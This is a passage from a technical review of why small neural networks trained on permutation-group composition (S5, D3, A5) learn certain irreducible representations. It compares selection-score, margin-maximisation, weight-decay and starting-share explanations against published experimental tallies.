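For k = 2, the sign irrep scores twice as high as any other. Among the faithful irreps, the four-dimensional ones score only 12% higher than the five-dimensional ones and 22% higher than the six-dimensional one. Marchetti and colleagues report that networks tend to learn irreps of similar strength at the same time, so differences this small may not produce separate steps. The gap is larger for k = 5, where the four-dimensional irreps score more than twice as high as the six-dimensional one.

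Standard and standard-sign have the same score for every k, as do 5d-a and 5d-b. The theorem requires the scores to be distinct, which is true for almost every encoding but not for one-hot inputs on S5.

When irreps tie, a neuron can still reach a higher utility with one of them than with a mixture. For example, dividing its squared weight equally between standard and standard-sign would reduce its best utility from 0.5 to about 0.35. But the score doesn't predict that standard will be learned before standard-sign, so it can't explain why the networks trained by Chughtai and colleagues learned standard more often.

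### How the encoding can reverse the order

For k = 2, the score depends on the cube of the encoding's strength but only on the square root of the dimension. A modest change in the encoding can therefore outweigh a large difference in dimension. The following hypothetical encoding of S5 gives larger irreps somewhat greater strength:

| Irreps | Strength | Score for k = 2 | Score for k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
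| sign | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| standard, standard-sign | 1.3 | 1.10 | 0.71 |
| 5d-a, 5d-b | 1.4 | 1.23 | 0.77 |
| 6d | 1.5 | 1.38 | 0.84 |

For k = 2, this encoding completely reverses the order, so the 6d irrep comes first and the sign irrep comes last. For k = 3, the sign irrep is first again, but the other irreps are still in reverse order.

For k = 2, the six-dimensional irrep needs 35% more strength than the sign to match the sign's score, but only 7% more than a four-dimensional irrep to match that irrep's score. The strength it needs to match the sign rises with k but never exceeds √6 (about 2.45) times the sign's strength.

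The prediction that lower-dimensional irreps are learned first therefore applies to one-hot inputs and encodings close to them. In general, the order depends on both the encoding and the dimension. Marchetti and colleagues demonstrate this for k = 2 on several groups, using encodings whose strengths they chose to produce clearly separated steps. They found that the steps were cleaner when lower-dimensional irreps were also much stronger in the encoding. Such experiments can show that networks learn irreps in the order the score predicts, but they cannot isolate the effect of dimension.

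### The test on the symmetries of a triangle

To isolate the effect of dimension, Marchetti and colleagues trained networks with one-hot inputs on D3, the six symmetries of a triangle. Apart from the trivial irrep, D3 has only a one-dimensional sign irrep and a two-dimensional irrep. Their scores are distinct, so the theorem applies. They varied the sequence length from 2 to 5:

| k | Score of the sign | Score of the two-dimensional irrep | Scale of starting weights | Learning rate |
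|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.71 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 4 | 1 | 0.35 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | 1 | 0.25 | 2 × 10⁻³ | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |

The networks learned the sign first, and the delay before they learned the two-dimensional irrep grew with k, as the theory predicts.

However, the starting weights were 10,000 times larger for k = 5 than for k = 2, and the learning rate doubled after k = 2. Some adjustment was unavoidable, because networks with the smallest starting scale would never have finished the longer task. In Kunin and colleagues' formula, the utility a neuron must accumulate before it becomes active grows roughly as 1/size for k = 2 and as 1/size⁴ for k = 5, where size is the overall size of the neuron's starting weights.

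But these settings speed up or slow down all of training, so the delay in training steps could change for reasons unrelated to dimension. The ratio of the times at which a network learns the two irreps would be a better measure.

D3 also can't test the part of the prediction that is most in doubt for S5, because it only allows a comparison between the sign, which cannot solve the task, and a single faithful irrep. A5 would be a better test because it has faithful irreps of dimensions 3, 4 and 5. For k = 5 their scores would be 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04, far enough apart to show the order if the theory is right.

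### Whether neurons find the best irrep

The theorem identifies the irrep with the highest possible utility, but it does not show that a neuron will learn that irrep. A dormant neuron starts in a random direction and moves only by small improvements, so it can stop at a local maximum, where every small change lowers the utility.

In their analysis of modular addition, Kunin and colleagues state that there are no local maxima apart from the best frequency. This appears to be a mistake. For k = 2, an S5 neuron that uses only the standrd irrep has a maximum utility of 0.5. If a neuron at this maximum moves 1% of its squared weight to the sign irrep, which has twice the score, the standard part of its utility falls to 0.4925 and the sign part adds only 0.01^(3/2) = 0.001. The total falls to 0.4935, so the neuron stays with the standard irrep. The same holds for any two irreps or frequencies,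 because the loss is proportional to the amount moved and the gain to its 3/2 power, so a small enough move lowers the utility.

A neuron's starting direction therefore determines which irrep it settles on, and the score affects how quickly it then grows. In a wide network, some neurons should settle on each irrep, and the neurons for higher-scoring irreps should still tend to become active first. In a narrow network, there may be no neuron that settles on a given high-scoring irrep. He and colleagues find that their version of utility also favors lower-dimensional irreps, but report that random starting weights lead more neurons to higher-dimensional ones.

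The size of the starting weights matters too. For k = 2, a neuron that starts 12% larger needs about 12% less accumulated utility, enough to cancel the advantage of a four-dimensional irrep over a five-dimensional one. Marchetti and colleagues remove this effect by giving each neuron a learning rate that depends on its current size, which ordinary training does not do.

### Whether active neurons stay aligned

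To extend the proof past the first irrep, Marchetti and colleagues make the simplifying assumptions that a whole set of neurons for the same irrep becomes active at once and that these neurons stay aligned with that irrep while they grow. If the neurons did not stay aligned, the remaining error would no longer separate neatly into irreps that the network has learned and irreps that it has not.

They support the second assumption with measurements. In their networks, each neuron quickly concentrated on one irrep and stayed approximately concentrated while it grew. The pattern became clearer as they made the starting weights smaller.

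Marchetti and colleagues also have a partial proof. When a neuron squares the sum of its two inputs, it produces a useful product of the two and an unwanted square of each. They show that the part of the loss that comes from the products never pushes a neuron towards a different irrep. The squares can still do so until the neurons cancel them.

Kunin and colleagues presented a full proof for modular addition, but it overlooks a case. Squaring a wave of frequency f produces a wave of frequency 2f, and multiplying this by the original wave produces one of frequency 3f. The gradient can therefore push a neuron from f towards 3f, but the proof treats all such terms as averaging to zero.

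The sign irrep of S5 avoids this problem because its values are only +1 and −1, and squaring or multiplying them produces only the trivial and sign irreps. The prediction that the sign irrep is learned first therefore doesn't depend on the alignment assumption, but the predicted order of the four-, five- and six-dimensional irreps does.

### What each irrep contributes, and how many neurons it needs

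Marchetti and colleagues give an exact formula for what the active neurons compute once they have minimised the loss for an irrep. With one-hot inputs and k = 2, an irrep of S5 adds d·χ(abc⁻¹)/120 to the output for candidate c. This is the same character score as in the last step of GCR. Adding these terms for all the irreps, including the trivial one, gives 1 for the right answer and 0 for every other candidate.

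Learning an irrep of S5 with dimension d removes d²/119 of the initial loss, so the 6d irrep removes the most and the sign irrep the least. This fraction is almost the same as the irrep's share of the random starting weights. If networks first learned whatever reduced the loss most, they would learn the irreps in the reverse of the predicted order. Utility measures how fast a small neuron can start growing, not how much the loss falls once enough neurons have grown.

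Larger irreps also need more neurons. Marchetti and colleagues prove that a network can solve the task exactly if the number of neurons is at least

(k + 1) · 2ᵏ · Σ dᵏ⁺¹,

where the sum runs over the non-trivial irreps and counts each complex irrep and its conjugate once. The score for a candidate involves a product of k + 1 matrices, whose trace has dᵏ⁺¹ terms. For each term, 2ᵏ neurons can multiply the k numbers that depend on the inputs. The factor k + 1 comes from extra copies that cancel unwanted terms for complex irreps.

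For S5, the formula gives 7,140 neurons for k = 2 and 97,888 for k = 3. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary. S5 has no complex irreps, so the extra copies can be dropped, and two squaring neurons are enough to multiply two numbers. Together, these changes reduce the count for k = 2 to 1,190 neurons, still far more than the 128 in the main S5 network.

Marchetti and colleagues tested the formula in 2,205 training runs on cyclic groups. The width needed for near-perfect solutions grew with group size and sequence length, as the formula predicts. Somewhat narrower networks often did well with partial solutions, but their training could be unstable. The proof of the learning order does not cover these narrower networks because it assumes that the network learns each irrep exactly before starting the next.

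The exponential growth with k is specific to networks with one hidden layer. Marchetti and colleagues construct recurrent networks, which process one element at a time, and deeper networks, which combine elements in pairs. In both, the width needed for each multiplication does not grow with k. They do not prove that training finds these solutions or that the networks would learn the irreps in the same order.

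### Other activation functions

Chughtai and colleagues trained their S5 networks with ReLU, which is not a polynomial. Marchetti and colleagues argue that many smooth activation functions should behave like polynomials, because a polynomial approximates them well near zero, where the weights start. For this to hold, the polynomial must contain a term of degree k, since only that term multiplies all k inputs together.

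Most results from experiments on cyclic groups fit this prediction. Networks using tanh for k = 3 or GeLU for k = 2 had learning curves similar to those of networks using polynomial activations. With tanh for k = 2 and GeLU for k = 3, networks seemed to learn several irreps at about the same time. A plausible explanation is that the Taylor expansion around zero has no squared term for tanh and no cubed term for GeLU, but this doesn't explain how these networks do learn the task.

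ReLU gave similar curves, with a comparable order of irreps. The argument about smooth functions doesn't explain this, because ReLU has a corner at zero and no polynomial approximates it there in the same way. The test used a cyclic group, where nearly all the irreps have the same effective dimension, so the order mostly reflects the encoding. The result therefore has limited relevance to S5, and it doesn't show that ReLU networks with one-hot inputs learn smaller irreps before larger ones.

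### The claim of strong universality

Marchetti and colleagues write that their theory "establishes a form of strong universality" for networks trained on group composition, meaning that the networks learn irreps in order of dimension. They suggest that Chughtai and colleagues had trouble detecting this order because the effect is small for k = 2.

This is a much weaker claim than strong universality as Chughtai and colleagues defined it, because networks that learn dimensions in the same order can still learn different irreps. Two networks could both learn the sign first and a four-dimensional irrep second, but one could learn standard and the other standard-sign, as the S5 transformers did. The score does not determine which of the two a network learns. In the setting of the theorem, sufficiently wide networks do all end up with the same irreps, but only because they must learn every irrep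 in the encoding to minimize squared error.

The suggestion that the effect was too small to detect is reasonable for the faithful irreps of S5, whose scores differ by at most 22%. It doesn't apply to the sign representation, whose score is twice that of any other irrep. The S5 networks did consistently learn the sign representation early.

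## The explanation from accuracy gained per unit of weight

The theory of Marchetti and colleagues leaves out weight decay, which Chughtai and colleagues used in all their main S5 runs. Weight decay penalises large weights, which are needed to produce large logits. Training should therefore favour the irreps that separate the right answer from the wrong ones with the least weight.

Chughtai and colleagues raise this possibility, but they also report that standard-sign performs better than standard for the same total weight, which counts against it because the networks prefer standard. They give no calculation, but the character table of S5 is enough to make one.

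Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, use the same principle to explain grokking. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights, and argue that weight decay moves weight from inefficient circuits to efficient ones. A memorising circuit needs more weight for each extra training pair but a generalising circuit does not, so the generalising circuit is more efficient when there is enough data. They predicted that a grokked network would go back to memorising if they continued training it on a small enough dataset, and their experiments confirmed this. Every faithful irrep of S5 generalises, so the competition there is between generalising circuits, but weight decay should still favour the more efficient ones.

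### The gap for each irrep

The calculations that follow use the character table and, except where a source is named, do not come from the papers.

The relevant quantity is the gap between the logit of the right answer and the highest wrong logit. In a network that is already accurate, the loss is roughly e^(−gap) times the number of wrong answers with logits at or near that highest value, so each extra unit of gap divides the loss by about 2.7.

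To compare irreps, we need logits of equal size. The squares of each character add up to 120 over the 120 permutations, so every character has a mean square of 1. If a network's logits are exactly one character, their overall size is then the same whichever irrep it is. The gaps are:

- 0 for sign, because 59 wrong candidates have the same parity as the right answer
- 2 for standard (4 − 2)
- 3 for standard-sign (4 − 1)
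- 4 for each five-dimensional irrep (5 − 1)
- 5 for 6d (6 − 1)

By this measure, 6d is the best single irrep and sign is useless, which is almost the reverse of what the 50 networks learned. The measure does not account for irreps working in combination, or for logits of equal size requiring different amounts of weight.

### Why sign accompanies standard

As the main S5 network showed, the sign pushes away the ten closest rivals under standard, those that differ from the right answer by a swap. If the logits are the standard character plus c times the sign character, the gap to these ten grows from 2 to 2 + 2c, while the gap to the twenty that differ by a 3-cycle stays at 3. All other candidates are further away. The mean square of the logits is now 1 + c², so the gap at equal logit size is

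min(2 + 2c, 3) / √(1 + c²).

This equals 2 without the sign representation, peaks at about 2.68 when c = 0.5, and then declines, because more sign makes the logits larger without widening the gap. In the main S5 network, c was about 0.66, somewhat above the peak. The formula gives 2.50 for that value, a 25% wider gap than the standard representation alone would give.

The sign does not widen the gap of standard-sign, whose closest rivals include the same twenty 3-cycles. Without the sign, standard-sign has a 50% wider gap than standard, the other four-dimensional irrep. But S5 networks learn the sign very early, and once it is available, the gap of standard-sign is only 12% wider (3 against 2.68).

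### All six irreps together

A network could do much better by using every non-trivial irrep, each weighted in proportion to its dimension. The weighted characters then add up to 119 for the right answer and −1 for every wrong one, a gap of 120. The size of these logits is the square root of 119, or about 10.9, so the gap per unit of logit size is about 11. No other logits of that size can have a wider gap, because this mixture gives every wrong answer the same logit.

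That is four times the best result for standard and sign, yet networks in the 50-seed tally most often learned only two irreps. If weight decay explains the choice, the other irreps must require too much weight. How much they require depends on how one measures weight.

### The maximum-margin theorem

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, prove which irreps are best under one such measure, the margin, which is the smallest gap over all input pairs when the total weight is fixed. They study networks with one hidden layer, no biases and neurons that square their input. They measure weight with the L2,3 norm, which cubes the length of each neuron's weight vector, adds the cubes and takes the cube root.

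The theorem applies to groups whose irreps are all real, provided that the network is wide enough and that the sum of d^1.5 · χ(g) over the non-trivial irreps is negative for every element g except the identity. S5 meets this condition, though only just. The sum is −1 for swaps but −0.30 for 5-cycles. For such groups, every network with the maximum margin has two properties:

- Each neuron uses a single non-trivial irrep.
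- Every non-trivial irrep has at least one neuron.

For S5, the best network therefore includes the 6d irrep. For groups that fail the condition, such as larger symmetric groups, the best network may use only some of the irreps.

Morwani and colleagues tested the result on S5 with 2,000 squaring neurons, training for 75,000 steps with a small penalty on the L2,3 norm. The margin approached the theoretical maximum, each neuron settled on one irrep, and larger irreps had more neurons, as their construction predicts. Networks can thus learn all six irreps of S5, in the right conditions. (The character table in the paper swaps the rows for standard and standard-sign. This does not affect the theorem, but it would reverse the comparison between the two.)

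A result by other researchers links the theorem to training. It concerns the network with the lowest possible penalised loss as the penalty shrinks to zero, and it doesn't guarantee that training finds that network. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) point out in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* that the version of the theorem for modular addition describes the maximum-margin solution but not when its structure forms.

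### What the irreps cost

The construction in the proof uses the same number of neurons as the earlier width bound, with two squaring neurons for each of the d³ products in an irrep's character. Larger irreps need many more products, but their matrix entries are smaller, with a mean square of 1/d, so each neuron needs less weight.

Under the L2,3 norm, the cubed length of a neuron's weights falls as 1/d^1.5, where d is the irrep's dimension. One unit of a character takes d³ products, so the total cubed length scales as d^1.5. Compared with one unit of sign, this total is 8 times as large for one unit of standard and 14.7 times as large for one unit of 6d. Doubling an irrep's logits doubles its total.

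Ordinary weight decay is closer to a penalty on the sum of squared weights. The squared length of a neuron's weights falls only as 1/d, so the total is d² for one unit. More importantly, the penalty no longer grows in proportion to the logits. Scaling all of a neuron's weights by t multiplies its contribution by t³ but its squared weights by only t². Doubling an irrep's logits therefore multiplies the penalty by only 1.59, which favors concentrating on a few irreps.

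The table compares the two penalties. The third column gives the margin under the L2,3 norm as a share of the maximum. The last column gives the sum of squared weights needed to produce the same gap, relative to the sum for standard-sign.

| Irreps | Gap at equal logit size | Share of maximum L2,3 margin | Squared weight for the same gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 2 | 55% | 1.31 |
| standard-sign | 3 | 83% | 1.00 |
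| one five-dimensional irrep | 4 | 79% | 1.29 |
| 6d | 5 | 75% | 1.60 |
| standard + ½ sign | 2.68 | 78% | 1.04 |
| standard-sign + ½ 5d-b | 5.37 | 97% | 1.25 |
| all six, in proportion to dimension | 11.0 | 100% | 1.85 |

The combination of all six irreps is best under the L2,3 norm and worst under squared weights. Even under the L2,3 norm, its advantage is much smaller than expected from the logits. Standard-sign and 5d-b together reach 97% of the maximum, so the other four irreps add almost nothing.

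When weights are squared, standard and sign together need at most 4% more weight than the option in the table that needs the least, and 6d needs a lot. This is much closer to what Chughtai and colleagues observed. The figures are only a rough guide because they assume squaring neurons and the particular circuit in the proof. A circuit with fewer, larger neurons could need less squared weight.

The same calculation shows why a network should give up memorising. Morwani and colleagues describe a circuit that uses two neurons for each input pair and ignores the group's structure. Even if it stores only the 5,760 training pairs, its best L2,3 margin on them is about a third lower than that of the standard representation combined with half as much of the sign representation. The two margins would be equal at roughly 3,700 training pairs, or 26% of the table.

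### Why networks may stop at two or three irreps

The main S5 network uses ReLU, but it has the same economy of scale as a squaring network. Its signal passes through three successive sets of weights (the look-up tables, the linear layer and the output weights), so scaling all three by t multiplies the logits by t³. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that splitting the input weights into two stages may encourage a network to learn few irreps.

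An experiment by Morwani and colleagues on addition modulo 71 fits this account. They trained a ReLU network with an ordinary squared-weight penalty and only two sets of weights, so the logits and the penalty both grow as t². This removes the economy of scale, and the network's neurons spread almost evenly over all the frequencies. So neither ReLU nor the squared penalty is enough to make a network learn only a few irreps.

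The same reasoning could explain why transformers learned fewer irreps than the main type of network. In a one-layer transformer, the signal can pass through six sets of weights: the embedding, two in the attention layer, two in the hidden layer and the output. Producing the logits with two similar circuits that contribute equally, instead of with one, requires 26% more total squared weight with three sets of weights and 59% more with six. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying the number of layers and nothing else.

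Varma and colleagues found a similar dependence in a simple model of two competing circuits. The less efficient circuit keeps either a reduced share of the weight or none, depending on how quickly the logits grow as the weights increase. They add that when two circuits are about equally efficient, the random starting weights may determine which one dominates. Several representations in the table are close enough in efficiency for this to be plausible in S5.

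Limited width also disfavors large irreps. With two neurons per product, a four-dimensional irrep needs 128 neurons, a five-dimensional one 250, and a six-dimensional one 432. All six irreps together need 1,190, which is the earlier width bound. Networks with 128 ReLU neurons sometimes learned five-dimensional irreps, so they must use a method that needs fewer neurons, but larger matrices should still need more neurons than smaller ones.

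Finally, an irrep that would be useful once learned can be hard to start learning. When a circuit's weights have a small scale t, its contribution to the logits is proportional to t³ and its weight penalty is proportional to t². Near zero, the penalty therefore always exceeds the benefit, and weight decay tends to remove the circuit before it grows large enough to help. Networks can sometimes overcome this barrier, because AdamW, the optimiser that Chughtai and colleagues used, rescales updates so that small gradients can still produce sizeable steps. The S5 network that grokked twice, for example, added 5d-b late in training. But the barrier favours irreps that become established early, whatever their eventual efficiency, which fits the influence of starting weights that He and colleagues reported.

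### Why networks learn sign first and sometimes lose it

Networks learn the sign irrep before anything else, even though its gap on its own is zero. At the start of training, a network gives every candidate about the same probability, and lowering the score of any wrong answer helps equally. The benefit of an irrep therefore depends on its average gap over all wrong answers, which is proportional to d. Dividing by d^1.5, the weight needed as measured by the L2,3 norm, gives 1/√d, which is exactly the score that Marchetti and colleagues derive for products of two elements. Morwani and colleagues similarly observe that if all wrong answers counted equally, the best neurons would use only the sign.

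As training progresses, more of the loss comes from the closest rivals, and the sign becomes useful mainly as a supplement. This also helps explain the extra sign in the main network. Beyond c = 0.5, more sign does not widen the gap, but it still pushes away the ten swaps, which lowers the loss, and it takes only an eighth as much weight as standard. At the main network's loss, the mixture with the smallest L2,3 norm has a ratio of about 0.58, closer to the measured 0.66.

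The two S5 transformers that learned sign and standard-sign are harder to explain, since sign does not widen that gap at all. However, standard-sign has forty closest rivals to the right answer, and sign separates the right answer from the twenty that have the opposite parity. Under the L2,3 norm, adding a first small amount of sign lowers the loss 2.7 times as fast as adding more standard-sign for the same increase in the norm. At the loss these transformers reached, the best mixture has about one part sign to nine parts standard-sign, which still puts sign far above the threshold for a key representation.

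Some small networks dropped the sign late in training and learned a larger irrep instead. Chughtai and colleagues do not say which irreps replaced it, but the character table suggests a possible explanation. If a network combines standard and 5d-b in equal amounts, the gap is 8, and the swaps are no closer than the double swaps such as (1 2)(3 4). Double swaps are even permutations, so the sign has the same value on them as on the identity, and adding it no longer widens the gap.

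### Standard against standard-sign

The preference for standard remains the main difficulty for this explanation. Standard-sign is better than standard under every measure in the table, and adding the sign to standard narrows the difference without reversing it. These measures can explain a near tie, but not a preference for standard.

The estimates of how much weight each irrep needs may be wrong for ReLU networks. In the circuits that Wu and colleagues found, standard needs 25 neurons and standard-sign needs 100, so standard-sign could take more weight even though its character has a wider gap. The four S5 transformers are slight evidence for this, because the two that learned standard had lower test losses than the two that learned standard-sign. But there are only two runs of each kind, and Chughtai and colleagues do not report the networks' total weights, so the runs do not show which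 irrep performs better for a fixed amount of weight.

Researchers could measure this directly by building both circuits into ReLU networks of the same width and comparing their losses at equal total weight. They could also repeat the 50 seeds at several strengths of weight decay, which should change the choice of irreps if decay drives it. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) lists as an open problem the general question of how likely a network is to learn each set of irreps for a given group, as a function of its width and the strength of the decay. Levine says a theorem answering this question would have to explain the tables that Chughtai and colleagues published.

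## How the three explanations fare against the S5 results

Besides the order of learning and the cost in weight, He and colleagues offer a third explanation, in which neurons tend to settle on the irreps that hold more of their random starting weights. Each of the three explanations uses a different number. The selection score of Marchetti and colleagues measures how fast a small neuron devoted to an irrep can start to grow. The starting share, which He and colleagues use to explain why some irreps end up with more neurons than others, is the fraction of the random starting weights that lies in an irrep. The answer gap is the difference between the right answer's logit and the highest wrong answer's logit when every irrep's logits have the same overall size.

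| Irrep | Selection score (two inputs) | Starting share | Answer gap | Frequency across 50 networks | Listed runs (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sign | 1 | 0.8% | 0 | among the two most common | 8 |
| standard | 0.5 | 13.3% | 2 | among the two most common | 6 |
| standard-sign | 0.5 | 13.3% | 3 | less common | 3 |
| 5d-a | 0.447 | 20.8% | 4 | less common | 1 |
| 5d-b | 0.447 | 20.8% | 4 | less common | 1 |
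| 6d | 0.408 | 30% | 5 | never | 0 |

Of the three explanations, the score fits the S5 results best. It ranks sign first by a wide margin and 6d last. But it explains the absence of 6d less well than this ranking suggests, because 6d scores only 18% below standard, and under the theory a network eventually learns every irrep. Explaining why 6d never appears therefore requires an additional reason for training to stop early.

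The starting-share explanation comes from an experiment on S4, the 24 permutations of four objects. He et al. trained a very wide network and counted the neurons that settled on each irrep. More neurons settled on the larger irreps, even though a neuron can reach a higher energy (their equivalent of utility) with a smaller one. They suggest that a neuron starts with more of its weights in the larger irreps and that training amplifies this lead. They did not prove this pattern, but they do have a proof for abelian groups of odd order, where every irrep is one-dimensional over the complex numbers and the neurons spread evenly over the non-trivial irreps.

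The starting share is a very poor predictor of which irreps an S5 network will contain, since it would make 6d the most common and sign the rarest. The answer gap has the same problem unless one accounts for the weight each irrep needs. 6d needs a lot of weight, while adding sign to standard takes little. None of the three numbers explains why networks learn standard more often than standard-sign. The score and the starting share are equal for the two, and the answer gap would predict the reverse.

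### Three different questions

The three explanations agree about the start of training, so they conflict less than the table suggests. While the logits are close to zero, cross-entropy (the loss used for S5) and squared error both decrease when a neuron raises the right answer's logit above the average over all candidates. Marchetti and colleagues' utility and He and colleagues' energy are then the same function, up to a constant, and its maximum for an irrep of dimension d is proportional to 1/√d. The answer-gap explanation gives the same formula at this stage because all wrong answers still count equally.

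Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, reaches the same ranking for networks with squaring neurons. Tian's energy falls as 1/d because it squares the match that the score measures. Tian also proves that the energy has separate local maxima, or peaks, each belonging to a single irrep or a conjugate pair. The height of a peak affects how soon its neurons grow, but not how many end up there. Small irreps can therefore have higher peaks while large irreps collect more neurons, as He and colleagues saw on S4.

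Tian also analyses a simplified competition between features, in which each neuron learns the feature with the largest product of strength and starting size. If we apply this roughly to S5, the strength is 1/√d and the typical starting size is proportional to d, so the product grows as √d. That would give the 6d irrep an advantage of about 2.4 to 1 over the sign irrep. The real advantage is probably smaller, because a trained neuron uses a single rank-one pattern within its irrep, while the starting weights are spread over all d² matrix entries.

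Weight decay raises the question of which circuits last once they have formed, which neither the score nor the starting share addresses. An irrep can appear early and use few neurons but still disappear later, as sign did in some of the small networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained.

### The 119 standard neurons and 7 sign neurons

The main S5 network has 119 standard neurons and 7 sign neurons, a ratio of 17 to 1, which is close to the 16 to 1 ratio of the two irreps' starting shares. So the number of neurons rises with dimension here too, even though sign appears in at least as many networks as standard. Both can be true because the tally across networks counts an irrep as present regardless of how many neurons it has.

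The close match between 17 and 16 is probably a coincidence. Suppose that each neuron's chance of settling on an irrep equalled that irrep's share of the non-trivial starting weights. A network with 128 neurons would then have, on average:

- 1 sign neuron
- 17 neurons each for standard and standard-sign
- 27 neurons for each five-dimensional irrep
- 39 neurons for 6d

The main network has none of the last four irreps and seven times as many standard neurons as this explanation predicts. The explanation also implies that about a third of networks would have no sign neurons, but Stander and colleagues found them in all 128 of their networks.

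The size of the circuit better explains the number of sign neurons. Chughtai and colleagues report that networks often had exactly four, the minimum for the circuit they describe. Random draws at the rate above would produce exactly four in only about 2% of networks. The researchers suggest that the number of neurons for each irrep depends on how many ReLUs it takes to multiply its matrices.

Timing also counts against a direct role for the starting weights. The main network learned the standard irrep around epoch 50,000. Weight decay halves an otherwise unchanged weight about every 700 steps, so by then such a weight would have shrunk to less than 10⁻²¹ of its original size. The starting weights can still influence the outcome, but only through their effect on what the network learned while memorising. The theory of He and colleagues has no memorisation phase, because their networks train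 on every pair and have no weight decay.

Starting share may matter together with circuit size. A full circuit of the kind Wu and colleagues describe takes 25 neurons for standard, 100 for standard-sign and 400 for 6d. Based on the averages above, a new network would have 17 of the 25 neurons needed for standard, but only 17 of the 100 for standard-sign and 39 of the 400 for 6d. This would explain the preference for standard and the absence of 6d.

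However, the same calculation gives one of the five-dimensional irreps 27 of the 36 neurons it needs, so networks should learn it as often as the standard irrep, and the recorded results don't show this. The calculation also assumes that neurons keep their first irrep, but if the averages are right, most of the 119 standard neurons must have started with a different one.

If a shortage of neurons prevents networks from learning 6d, much wider networks should learn it. Chughtai and colleagues saw no effect of width on which irreps their main type of network learned, but they tried at most 256 neurons, too few for a full 6d circuit. None of their four transformers trained on S5 learned 6d, even with 512 neurons. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because by the same averages about 155 of those neurons would start on 6d, far short of 400. The 2,000-neuron networks that Morwani and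 colleagues trained on S5 did learn 6d, but they also used squaring neurons and a different weight penalty, so width may not be the reason.

### Standard and standard-sign in squaring networks

For networks with squaring neurons, a symmetry argument shows that no explanation based on the start of training can account for a preference for standard. Each neuron has left weights l(a), right weights r(b) and output weights u(c). Multiplying each weight by the sign of its permutation turns a standard neuron into a standard-sign neuron and vice versa. It also swaps 5d-a with 5d-b and turns a 6d neuron into another 6d neuron.

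The useful part of the neuron's output is 2u(c)l(a)r(b). The change multiplies it by the signs of a, b and c, whose product is +1 whenever c = ab, so the neuron matches the right answers exactly as well as before. Random starting weights are also equally likely to take the original or the changed values. Early training on the full table must then produce standard and standard-sign neurons in equal numbers on average. This applies to Marchetti's, He's and Tian's networks.

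Later training breaks the symmetry, because the same change turns sign into the trivial irrep, which cannot help identify an answer. But this doesn't clearly favour standard either. Once a network has used sign to rule out candidates of the wrong parity, standard and standard-sign give identical scores to the remaining candidates, because their characters differ only on odd permutations.

ReLU breaks the symmetry from the beginning. Reversing the sign of one input to a squaring neuron changes only the product term, but doing so in a ReLU neuron also changes other terms that depend on both inputs. The activation function is therefore the most likely source of the preference. A ReLU circuit also needs fewer neurons for the standard representation, which fits this explanation. If ReLU is responsible, repeating the 50 S5 runs with squaring neurons and no other changes should remove most of the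 standard representation's lead.

### How much of the table the network sees

The theories of Marchetti and He assume that the network trains on every pair. Tian proves a result for incomplete tables. If the training pairs are a random sample, the energy keeps its local maxima for irreps of dimension d with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the number of pairs is at least of order

d² · M · log(M/δ),

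where M is the size of the group. With too few pairs, the maxima can shift to solutions that memorise.

The formula leaves out a constant factor, so for S5 it gives only the ratios between the numbers of pairs that different irreps need. By this bound, a five-dimensional irrep needs 1.56 times as many pairs as a four-dimensional one, and the six-dimensional irrep needs 2.25 times as many. If four-dimensional irreps become learnable at 25% of the table, the thresholds would be 39% for the five-dimensional irreps and 56% for the six-dimensional one. The 25% figure is near the point where Power and colleagues found that generalisation on S5 slows sharply.

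Chughtai and colleagues trained on 40% of the S5 table. On these figures, their networks could only just learn five-dimensional irreps and could not learn 6d, which matches the tally. The agreement depends on the assumed 25%, and Tian's theorem gives a number of pairs that is sufficient but may not be necessary. The theorem also covers squaring neurons rather than ReLU. Still, it offers a reason why many neurons might learn 6d when a network is trained on the whole table and none when it is trained on 40%. Training on 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the table would show whether 6d appears as the share increases.

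Tian's experiments support the dependence on group size. In modular addition, the share of the table that networks needed fell roughly in proportion to log(M)/M as the group grew. These experiments do not test the factor d², because the complex irreps of these groups all have dimension one.

### Differences between the training setups

The S5 networks differ from the theoretical models in several other ways. The last column of the table describes the assumptions behind the answer-gap calculations.

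| | Chughtai and colleagues | Marchetti and colleagues | He and colleagues | Tian | Answer gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Loss** | cross-entropy | squared error | cross-entropy, simplified for small logits | squared error | cross-entropy |
| **Share of pairs seen** | 40% | 100% | 100% | 100%, or a random sample | 100% |
| **Activation** | ReLU | polynomial (a square for two inputs) | square | square | square |
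| **Starting scale** | not stated | close to zero | fixed-length weights, small output factor | small output weights | not considered |
| **Weight decay** | strength 1 | none | none | weak | central to the explanation |
| **Input encoding** | one-hot, then learned look-up tables | any suitable list, including one-hot | one-hot | one-hot | one-hot |

The choice of loss should not change which irrep comes first, since the two losses agree near zero, but it can reverse the prediction about whether the network learns 6d. Squared error requires every irrep, and Tian proves that once a network has learned some of them, the energy has local maxima only on the missing ones. Training therefore keeps pushing neurons towards 6d until the network has learned it. Under cross-entropy, two irreps can be enough to make the loss tiny, and weight decay then works against adding more.

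The scale of the initial weights can also change the order, because a neuron that starts with larger weights needs less utility to become active. Tian adds that large initial output weights fill the early gradient with noise, so the hidden neurons may learn only once a clearer signal appears, after the network has memorised its training pairs. An order derived for tiny weights may not hold after such a delay.

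In Tian's analysis, the strength of this later signal is proportional to the weight decay, which therefore acts like a learning rate for the hidden neurons. On addition modulo 71, networks trained on 40% of the pairs grokked with a weight decay of 0.0002 and did not grok without it. This makes the answer-gap explanation harder to test by varying the decay, because stronger decay makes irreps that need large weights harder to keep but also makes every irrep appear sooner. Comparing networks after a fixed number of steps would mix the two effects, so each network would have to train until its set of irreps stopped changing.

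Replacing weight decay with another regularizer could also help separate the explanations. Chughtai and colleagues report that their networks also grok with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, but they don't report how often each irrep was learned in those runs. If the preference for the sign and standard representations persisted under dropout, the penalty on large weights could not be its main cause.

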